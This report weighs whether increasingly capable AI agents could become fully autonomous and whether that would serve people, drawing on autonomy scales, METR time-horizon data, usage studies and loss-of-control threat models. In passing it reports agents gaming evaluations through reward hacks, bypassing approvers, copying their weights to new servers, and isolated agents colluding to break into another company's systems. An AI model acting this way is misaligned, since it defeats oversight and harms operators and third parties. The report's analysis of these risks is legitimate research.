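# Could more intelligent machines become fully autonomous, and would that be good or bad for people?

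## What full autonomy means, and why it is not the same as intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers machines that do work which normally takes human intelligence, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. For most of the field's history, these machines were tools that produced an output when someone asked for one, and a person decided what to do with it. Since late 2024, companies have also sold agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and take the actions themselves, such as searching the web, editing files or placing orders. Agents have made an old speculative question practical. If machines keep getting more intelligent, will they become fully autonomous, running without people and perhaps deciding for themselves what to do? And would that be good or bad for people?

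The word "autonomous" makes this harder than it needs to be, because it covers three properties that can come apart.

### Three properties under one word

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, observes that "autonomy" in AI and robotics normally means operational autonomy, the ability to act without human guidance towards a fixed goal that someone else has set. Assembly-line robots have a modest amount of it. They do delicate work unattended, but Totschnig points out that they can do this only because people have prepared their surroundings in minute detail.

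Philosophers use "autonomy" in a stronger sense, to mean deciding for oneself which final goals to pursue. This report calls that goal autonomy. Totschnig's paper is about whether a machine could ever have it.

The third property, material independence, gets less attention. A machine has it if it can get the power, hardware, money and repairs it needs to keep running without human help.

One evening, a programmer asks a coding assistant, a program that writes and repairs software, to make a slow website load faster. By morning it has read several hundred files, rewritten some of them, run the tests and undone the changes that broke something, without asking a question. The assistant has high operational autonomy but no goal autonomy, because the programmer chose the goal and the assistant only worked out how to reach it. It has no material independence either, because it runs on a company's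 servers, on electricity the company buys, and stops when the subscription lapses.

If the assistant rented its own servers with money from freelance jobs, but went on speeding up websites because someone once told it to, it would have a good deal of material independence and still no goal of its own choosing. An assistant that picked its own projects but had to wait for approval before every edit would have goal autonomy and hardly any operational autonomy.

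Companies already sell systems with operational autonomy. There is little evidence for material independence, and most of it concerns software. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a large international team, found that AI models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new machines, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. In at least one laboratory study, though, experimenters presented a model with files as its own, and it copied them to new servers. One set of tests cited in the report used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so it is weak evidence about what systems could do by the autumn of 2026. But even a model that passed every such test would still depend on people to build, power and repair its hardware.

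Goal autonomy is the hardest of the three to define. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter in the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI, starts from Margaret Boden's analysis, which treats autonomy as a matter of degree. She considers an entity more autonomous the more its experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arise from within it rather than from an outside designer, and the more it can reflect on and change them. Machines can meet all of these criteria to some degree. Wheeler thinks they still fall short of what people fear in a superintelligent machine, which would also need to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. He admits that this raises further puzzles, starting with what would make a plan the machine's own.

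### Autonomy with little intelligence, and the reverse

None of the three properties is intelligence. Around 250 BCE, Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock with a regulator that kept the flow constant without anyone attending to it, even though the clock had no understanding. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists the clock among the forerunners of today's agents.

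In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety driver on board struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to investigators' preliminary findings, recounted by Wheeler, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car had to brake hard, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. People had given the car more autonomy than its perception could support.

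A system can also be intelligent without having much autonomy. In 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. They worked in a structured test on problems people gave them, and chose only the steps of their proofs.

Intelligence and autonomy are still connected, because people have more reason to leave a system alone if it makes fewer mistakes. Greater intelligence can therefore lead to greater autonomy partly through human decisions, and the most useful scale of autonomy makes those decisions visible.

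### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They rank agents on five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrate every level with the same agent and request. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

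At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent helps. The agent may offer search terms when the user opens a search engine, a summary when the user presses a button, or the rest of a half-written line of code. It carries out only what the user has asked for or approved.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it so that the agent reads the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.

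At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user which strands of the literature to pursue and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the work or ask for changes, but may no longer be able to edit the output directly or take over the task.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot get past or reaches an action that requires consent. It shows the user its plan but does not wait for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks for a yes or no.

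At level 5, the user is an observer who can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. The agent works around obstacles and delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts.

The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from a system's capability, or what it can do when asked. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow task.

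This seems right, but autonomy still depends partly on capability. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent's autonomy level by running it alone, then adding a little more human help each round until it passes a set mark. Under that test, a weak agent will never rate level 5 on a hard task, whatever its designer intended. So capability limits how much autonomy is useful, and the developer chooses a level below that limit.

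The levels can also overstate how much control the human has. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to start earning money by itself carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent that needs none, and that an approver who has stopped paying attention will click. The definition also covers only the autonomy that designers give an agent, so an agent built to seek approval would still count as level 4 if it found a way around its approver.

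Another scale, from Mitchell and colleagues, ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. It runs from no control, through choosing which function to run and when to stop, to writing and executing new code. They would forbid the development of systems at that highest level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the six levels used for self-driving cars to rate what share of its tasks a system performs without oversight. They rate goals on a separate scale, and only systems at the top of it generate their own goals, which fits the division between operational and goal autonomy.

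Whether fully autonomous agents already exist depends partly on the scale used. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition even of "agent", and they repeat a 2025 paper's statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet the overnight coding assistant writes and runs new code, which is how Mitchell and colleagues describe the highest level in their table, though their text adds "beyond predefined constraints". Feng and colleagues' example agent can write and run new code at every level of their scale, including the lowest.

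### The vocabulary of training and goals

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce text, including computer code. The model is a network of simple units, and its knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, rather than in rules written by programmers.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, many of them written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. The reward can be based on human ratings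 or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A system trained like this may behave as if it had goals, in that it keeps working towards some result when circumstances change. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If the coding assistant's final goal is a faster website, getting the server password and staying switched on until the job is done are instrumental goals.

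Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what the people it serves or affects intend or value. A system can be misaligned without having chosen its own goals. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had given the agent the goal of reaching that spot, and it had not chosen the goal in any sense a philosopher would recognise. The goal was a by-product of training, and such goals do not fit neatly into either operational or goal autonomy.

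Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and feel, and to use this to predict what they will do. Bengio and colleagues define it in machines purely by observable performance, so a system can have it without any inner experience. Deference is a system's readiness to let people stop, correct or overrule it.

### Autonomy that people can take back

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In the active form, the system itself undermines human control, which they say requires the capabilities to do so, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. They also describe a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily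 for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control.

High autonomy alone is neither of these. A level 5 agent is under control if it has a working off-switch and somebody is watching who is willing to use it. Autonomy that people have granted becomes loss of control when they can no longer take it back without intolerable losses. This could happen even with a machine that has no goal autonomy, if it pursued a fixed goal past the point where anyone could stop it.

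The line is not always clear. Imagine a hospital that hands its scheduling to an AI system and lets go of the staff who used to do it. The hospital can still switch the system off, but doing so gets harder each year. "People" is also too loose a word here, since those who grant autonomy are often not those who live with the results. The woman in Tempe, for example, had not agreed to anything. Wheeler suspects that society may not really be able to stop the military from handing control to autonomous weapons.

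### What counts as good or bad for people

Five things are worth judging separately. The first is survival. Some experts find human extinction through AI plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time. The second is welfare, meaning health, income, safety and contentment. The third is people's control over their own lives, which Bengio and colleagues call human autonomy. They describe it as the capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs, values and goals, without undue outside influence and with real options to choose from. The fourth is the ability to correct mistakes, both by halting a machine that misbehaves and by reversing a decision to rely on one. The fifth is who shares in the gains. AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital, and one study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimates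 that its effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries.

These can conflict. If a system managed a family's money better than the family could, the family would be better off but would run less of its own life. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on whether the family can change its mind. The ability to correct mistakes is therefore especially important. While people keep it, they have some chance of repairing a loss of welfare, self-rule or a fair share, but nobody would be left to repair extinction.

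## How a tool becomes a system that acts on its own

A coding assistant that works through the night is built on a program that predicts text. Developers turned such programs into agents by training them further and building other software around them. With each addition, the machine took over some decision that a person used to make.

### From predicting text to running a project

Pretraining produces a model that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A simple program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At this stage the model determines only how the text continues. A person writes the opening and decides when to stop and what to do with the result. Such a model is awkward to use. If you give it a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.

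Developers fixed this by training models to follow instructions. They had people write good answers to sample requests and rank the model's own answers, then adjusted the weights to make highly ranked answers more likely. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. Users no longer had to search for an opening that the model would continue with useful text, because the model could now infer what they meant, even from a vague request.

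A language model used as a tool becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop. They write an ordinary program, called a scaffold, that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The model only produces text, but when that text includes a request in an agreed format, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. To speed up the slow website, the model might write a request to open a file, then one to run a test, and then use the error message to try a different edit. The user now leaves it to the model to choose what to do next and to judge when the job is finished. Anthropic's definition of an agent, which Lassiter and Bent quote, is based on this kind of control, in which the language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. The user still decides which tools the agent gets and can have the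 scaffold ask permission before it runs anything.

Early agents often got stuck repeating the same steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, traced many failures to difficulty stringing actions together, more than to a lack of skill at single steps. Developers therefore began to use reinforcement learning inside the loop, rewarding the model for whole attempts that passed an automatic check. People specify the result, and the machine finds the method. Nobody has to anticipate or approve the method, and some methods are ones nobody wanted. When METR tests agents, its staff have to look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent got a passing score without doing the job as intended.

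Long jobs raise another difficulty because a model can take in only so much text at once. To work around this, developers let agents write notes, summarise earlier work and look up old files. Previously, a person kept track of the project between sessions and reminded the program what it had already tried. Now the agent chooses what to keep, and its later decisions depend on that choice. If it notes that a failed test passed, every later session starts from that mistake.

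Finally, one agent can manage others. It splits up a job, writes instructions for several more agents, often copies of the same model, and judges their results. People also run agents side by side. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that by mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. The agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. No researcher can follow that much work line by line, so each has to choose what to inspect.

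At the end of this sequence, a person still sets the goal, the permissions and the budget, and accepts or rejects the result. But competition gives companies reasons to drop some of those checks too.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of AI agents' abilities is the time horizon, which METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the time people need for a task rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

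According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had one of about four minutes. Lee also gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time as four months.

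These hours measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can run alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

The recent figures are also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, has stressed how noisy the measurement is. There are too few tasks hard enough that the newest models fail them. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the leading scores at the time, so one or two extra successes could shift an estimate considerably. METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes before METR enlarged the set in January 2026, though METR (2026) found that its new estimates generally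 fell within the old margins of error.

Even with perfect data, a tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon might not represent the same improvement at every point on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive and the later growth more impressive.

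A more basic complaint is that the benchmark's tasks are too tidy. A computer can score all of them, none involves interacting with other agents, and very few include a penalty for mistakes. But success on real work has risen too, so Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

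Witkin's argument is better supported on the level of performance. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the companies' data to estimate the length of tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap arises because task length depends on who is timed, and an expert who knows a project can work up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR hires. The rest is hard to explain unless real work is messier than the tests.

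Agents' success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

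Agents also compare less well with people as budgets grow. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved 78 times. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that each 1% gain cost people about $2,500, and that the budget above which people were better value than any of the agents was at most $3,300.

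### When someone can leave an agent alone

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job and the mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Someone watching single steps would hardly notice this improvement, but it means the agent usually completes the job instead of failing.

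An agent can make the same gain by catching its own errors. If it still goes wrong once in 100 steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error. Such self-correction probably accounts for much of the growth in horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes that growth mainly to agents being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

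The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate λ per minute of task length. It then completes a task of t minutes with probability e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of 0.693/λ, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.223/λ. So the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was about 0.09 times the 50% horizon, well short of the 93 minutes that a constant failure rate would have given.

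The likely reason is that agents fail on particular tasks more than at random. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again helps if it failed by bad luck, but not if it can never do the task. Users therefore need to know beforehand which tasks an agent can't do, and a task's length is a poor guide to this.

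The ratio of 0.09 is uncertain because it rests on few long tasks and METR has since corrected an error in its curve-fitting. The ratio may also be rising. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Still, someone who gave Opus 4.5 a five-hour job had to expect it to fail about half the time. To get four jobs in five done properly, they had to keep them under half an hour, and even that success rate would be terrible for a payroll or a pharmacy. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard does not address reliable performance at all. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Assuming a constant failure rate would put that horizon at about four minutes for Opus 4.5, while extending a curve of METR's type through the model's two published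 points puts it at about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about agents at the reliability that unattended work often requires.

How much this matters depends on how bad a failure would be. The programmer with the slow website can run the tests in the morning and throw away a bad version. But if an agent sends payments overnight, it may be impossible to reverse them.

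### How much autonomy people actually grant

People give AI agents much less autonomy than the longest time horizons might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Half of the stretches in which Claude Code worked without stopping lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew quickly, though. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat.

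The growth stayed smooth when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Users may have been building trust and trying harder jobs. Anthropic's own staff also stepped in less, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is decent evidence that people give coding agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. The evidence is weaker for other work, since nearly half of all the agent actions in Anthropic's wider data were software engineering.

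People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, but people who approve less in advance also leave more mistakes to interrupt, and we can't tell from the interruption rate how many mistakes they missed. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe, some participants misunderstood when an agent needed them to take over.

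The agent helps people supervise it by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Across the wider data, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on tasks of minimal complexity. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later or whether some of the actions were only simulations.

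Anthropic has also tried to measure autonomy in its own research, using an index it published in September 2026 that grades work by how much of it Claude does. The company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic labels AL4, Claude still works under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may judge the work of similar models generously. Anthropic also has an interest in a high number because it sells Claude.

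*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how far AI automates AI research, because benchmarks may not reflect what happens in practice. The closest thing to an independent check came in November, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and that fully autonomous contributions were still a smaller part of it. Readers cannot test these conclusions because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

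### Does a capable system have to be an agent?

This history doesn't prove that developers had to build agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that they could build very capable tools instead. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow them. Such a tool would work out which action best serves some purpose, then explain the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action.

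Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that the hard part is explaining the plan. A complicated plan has countless consequences, so the program has to choose which to show, and it can choose well only if it already represents what people care about. A driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check a plan to redesign a national power grid that way. Karnofsky was right that tools would come first, since chatbots reached the public years before capable agents did. Companies then built agents from the same models.

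The essayist Gwern Branwen had predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system that waits for a person to approve each action is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own. He also argued that a system will learn more and give better answers if it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and how long to think, so agency makes it better even at the work a tool is built to do.

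The rise in time horizons after developers began training models by reinforcement learning fits Gwern's argument well, but it is not a clean test, because models also developed in other ways over the same period. The argument also has a gap, since a system could be very good at choosing which calculation to run next without pursuing anything in the outside world. Gwern gives strong reasons to expect agents to win customers, but weaker ones to think that every hard problem requires them.

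Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI would become extremely capable but doubted that it would take the form of one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate, another design circuits, and others develop new services. He argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any of them pursuing long-term goals of its own.

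Much of today's software resembles this, with separate agents working on assigned tasks within fixed budgets. But the services are often copies of one general model, so they are less separate than Drexler imagined. Their separation is also only as good as the barriers people build. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another worked together to break into another company's systems. A group of services can act like one agent if they can communicate and share an aim.

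The most developed recent proposal is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would learn to explain what people do, whereas current models learn partly by imitating them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a danger in itself. It would have no goal to achieve in the world. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. Developers could also place it between an agent and the world, where it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

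The designers also have to prevent the system from developing agency. A forecast can make itself come true, for instance if predicting that a candidate will win persuades people to vote for her. A system with a hidden preference could exploit this. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask it some questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They would also fix the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's effects on the real world. Because this objective has a single best solution, they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making the system more accurate and safer.

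One objection to the proposal is that anyone with a good predictor can build an agent. A scaffold could query the predictor for the action most likely to make a company richer, carry it out, report the result and repeat. The combined system would pursue money even though the predictor has no goals of its own. So the proposal depends on who controls the predictor and what they connect to it. Gwern's economic argument also applies, since customers may prefer an agent that does the job to a system that explains it. Using the predictor as a guardrail is more promising because nobody has to give up agents. But the paper offers arguments rather than test results, and nobody yet knows whether such a system would keep up with the agents it had to judge.

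### What agents still depend on people for

So far, developers have built systems with growing operational autonomy. Goal autonomy is different, and none of the measurements above tests for it. METR's tasks come with a goal and a way to score it, and Claude Code starts from a user's request. Agents constantly invent instrumental goals, but only to serve a goal they already have. Even at OpenAI, specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

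The evidence on material independence comes mainly from tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other machines and keep the copies running. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides this into separate skills: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them elsewhere, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. It struggled to set up copies that would last. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success rates on such tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

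These results also predate the strongest models of 2026, but they are good evidence that models are gaining the software skills. Passing controlled tests of separate skills is still far from surviving on the open internet, where a copy would need a steady income and a host that did not shut it down. The income alone would be hard to find. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and OpenAI paid for it.

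## How people hand decisions over to machines

OpenAI pays for its agents' computing because it expects their work to be worth more than the bill. For the same reason, it protects their weights from theft and spends heavily on improving the next version. A machine could gain a great deal of autonomy through people's ordinary business decisions, without wanting it.

### What developers do on a machine's behalf

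Theorists have long predicted that an AI with almost any final goal would protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) points out that developers already do most of this for their systems.

He starts from the claim that today's language models have no fixed final goal. A model handles whatever each user asks for. The companies behind the models have more lasting aims, which they pursue by defending their models against attack and copying, buying chips and electricity, and training each version to be more capable than the last. These activities are close to the theorists' list. The main exception is that a model without a final goal has none to preserve, so companies guard its weights and instructions instead.

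A more capable model can then help with this work, such as by writing training code or looking for security holes. Whenever it does some part better or more cheaply than the staff, the company has a reason to hand that part over. People go from doing the work to reviewing it, and then to supervising it in general terms. Estep compares this to a car with two sets of controls. At first a person does all the driving while the system learns from every move, and by the end the person's steering wheel no longer works. He calls this "instrumental succession", because the job of protecting, supplying and improving the AI passes from people to the AI itself. Control over larger decisions may pass to the AI along with that job, without the AI having to seize it.

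The early steps are hard to dispute because they mostly describe what AI companies do, but the last step is weaker. A company that asks an agent to defend its servers has given the agent an instrumental goal, which the company can later remove. Estep thinks training and habit could turn such assignments into the machine's own lasting dispositions, but he offers no experiment that shows this happening. Companies also care more about their business than about any particular model, and they retire old models when better ones become available.

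People could lose control to AI systems even if those systems have no stake in what they decide. For example, an AI system might decide who may change a company's AI systems, for reasons that nobody on the staff can follow. Estep is fairly relaxed about where succession leads, partly because he favours merging humans with AI, but someone who rejects that remedy can still accept his account of how people lose control.

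### When a check stops paying

Simple arithmetic shows why a sensible manager might stop checking a machine's work. Imagine a firm that uses an agent to write software updates for central-heating boilers. An engineer's check costs $10 per update and catches 80% of errors. Each error that gets through costs the firm $1,000.

If the agent makes an error in 5% of updates, the check saves the firm 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 per update, which is more than the $10 it costs. If the agent improves so that only 0.5% of its updates contain an error, the check saves $4 but still costs $10, so the firm drops it. The check breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%.

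Suppose that each update also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fire that does $1 million of damage to people who have no contract with the firm, and that nobody traces the fire back to the update. If the check catches these flaws as often as others, it is worth another 0.0001 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $80 to society and nothing to the firm. The check therefore costs $10 and provides $84 worth of protection, but only $4 of that benefits the firm.

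The decision would look good in the firm's own records. Over 10,000 updates, the old agent made 500 ordinary errors and the engineer caught 400, so 100 reached customers. The new agent makes 50, and all of them reach customers, which is still half as many as before. But the expected number of fires rises from 0.2 to one, assuming that fires did not become rarer when ordinary errors did. They might have, but something that happens about once in 10,000 updates is too rare for most firms to learn about from experience.

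Liability could persuade the firm to keep the check, which would break even again if the firm expected to pay just 7.5% of the damage from a fire. But a firm with less than $75,000 could not pay that much, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to persuade it.

Inattention and competition also work against checking. An engineer who finds one error in 200 updates will probably start reading less carefully, and if she catches only 40% of errors, the check is worth $2 to the firm. A rival that drops the check comes out $6 ahead on every update and ships sooner. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of competition to put companies that insist on strict human oversight at a disadvantage, possibly until they can no longer compete.

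### What happened to code review

Software is the best place to study how people hand decisions over to machines, because programmers have delegated more than most people and their tools keep records. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Google and OpenAI also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure who made the important choices. They do show that to understand most of the new code at these companies, people now have to read code they didn't write.

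*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed those readers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each completed per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

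AI accounts for only part of that doubling. Developers chose when to start using it, and output was rising across the company anyway. For their main estimate, He et al. compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

The number of changes tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of changes at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. By rough arithmetic, about nine times as many changes went through without human review at the end as at the start.

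The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so reviewers kept reading carefully but covered a smaller part of the code. After He and colleagues adjusted for the author, month and size of each change, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review and drew slightly more comments.

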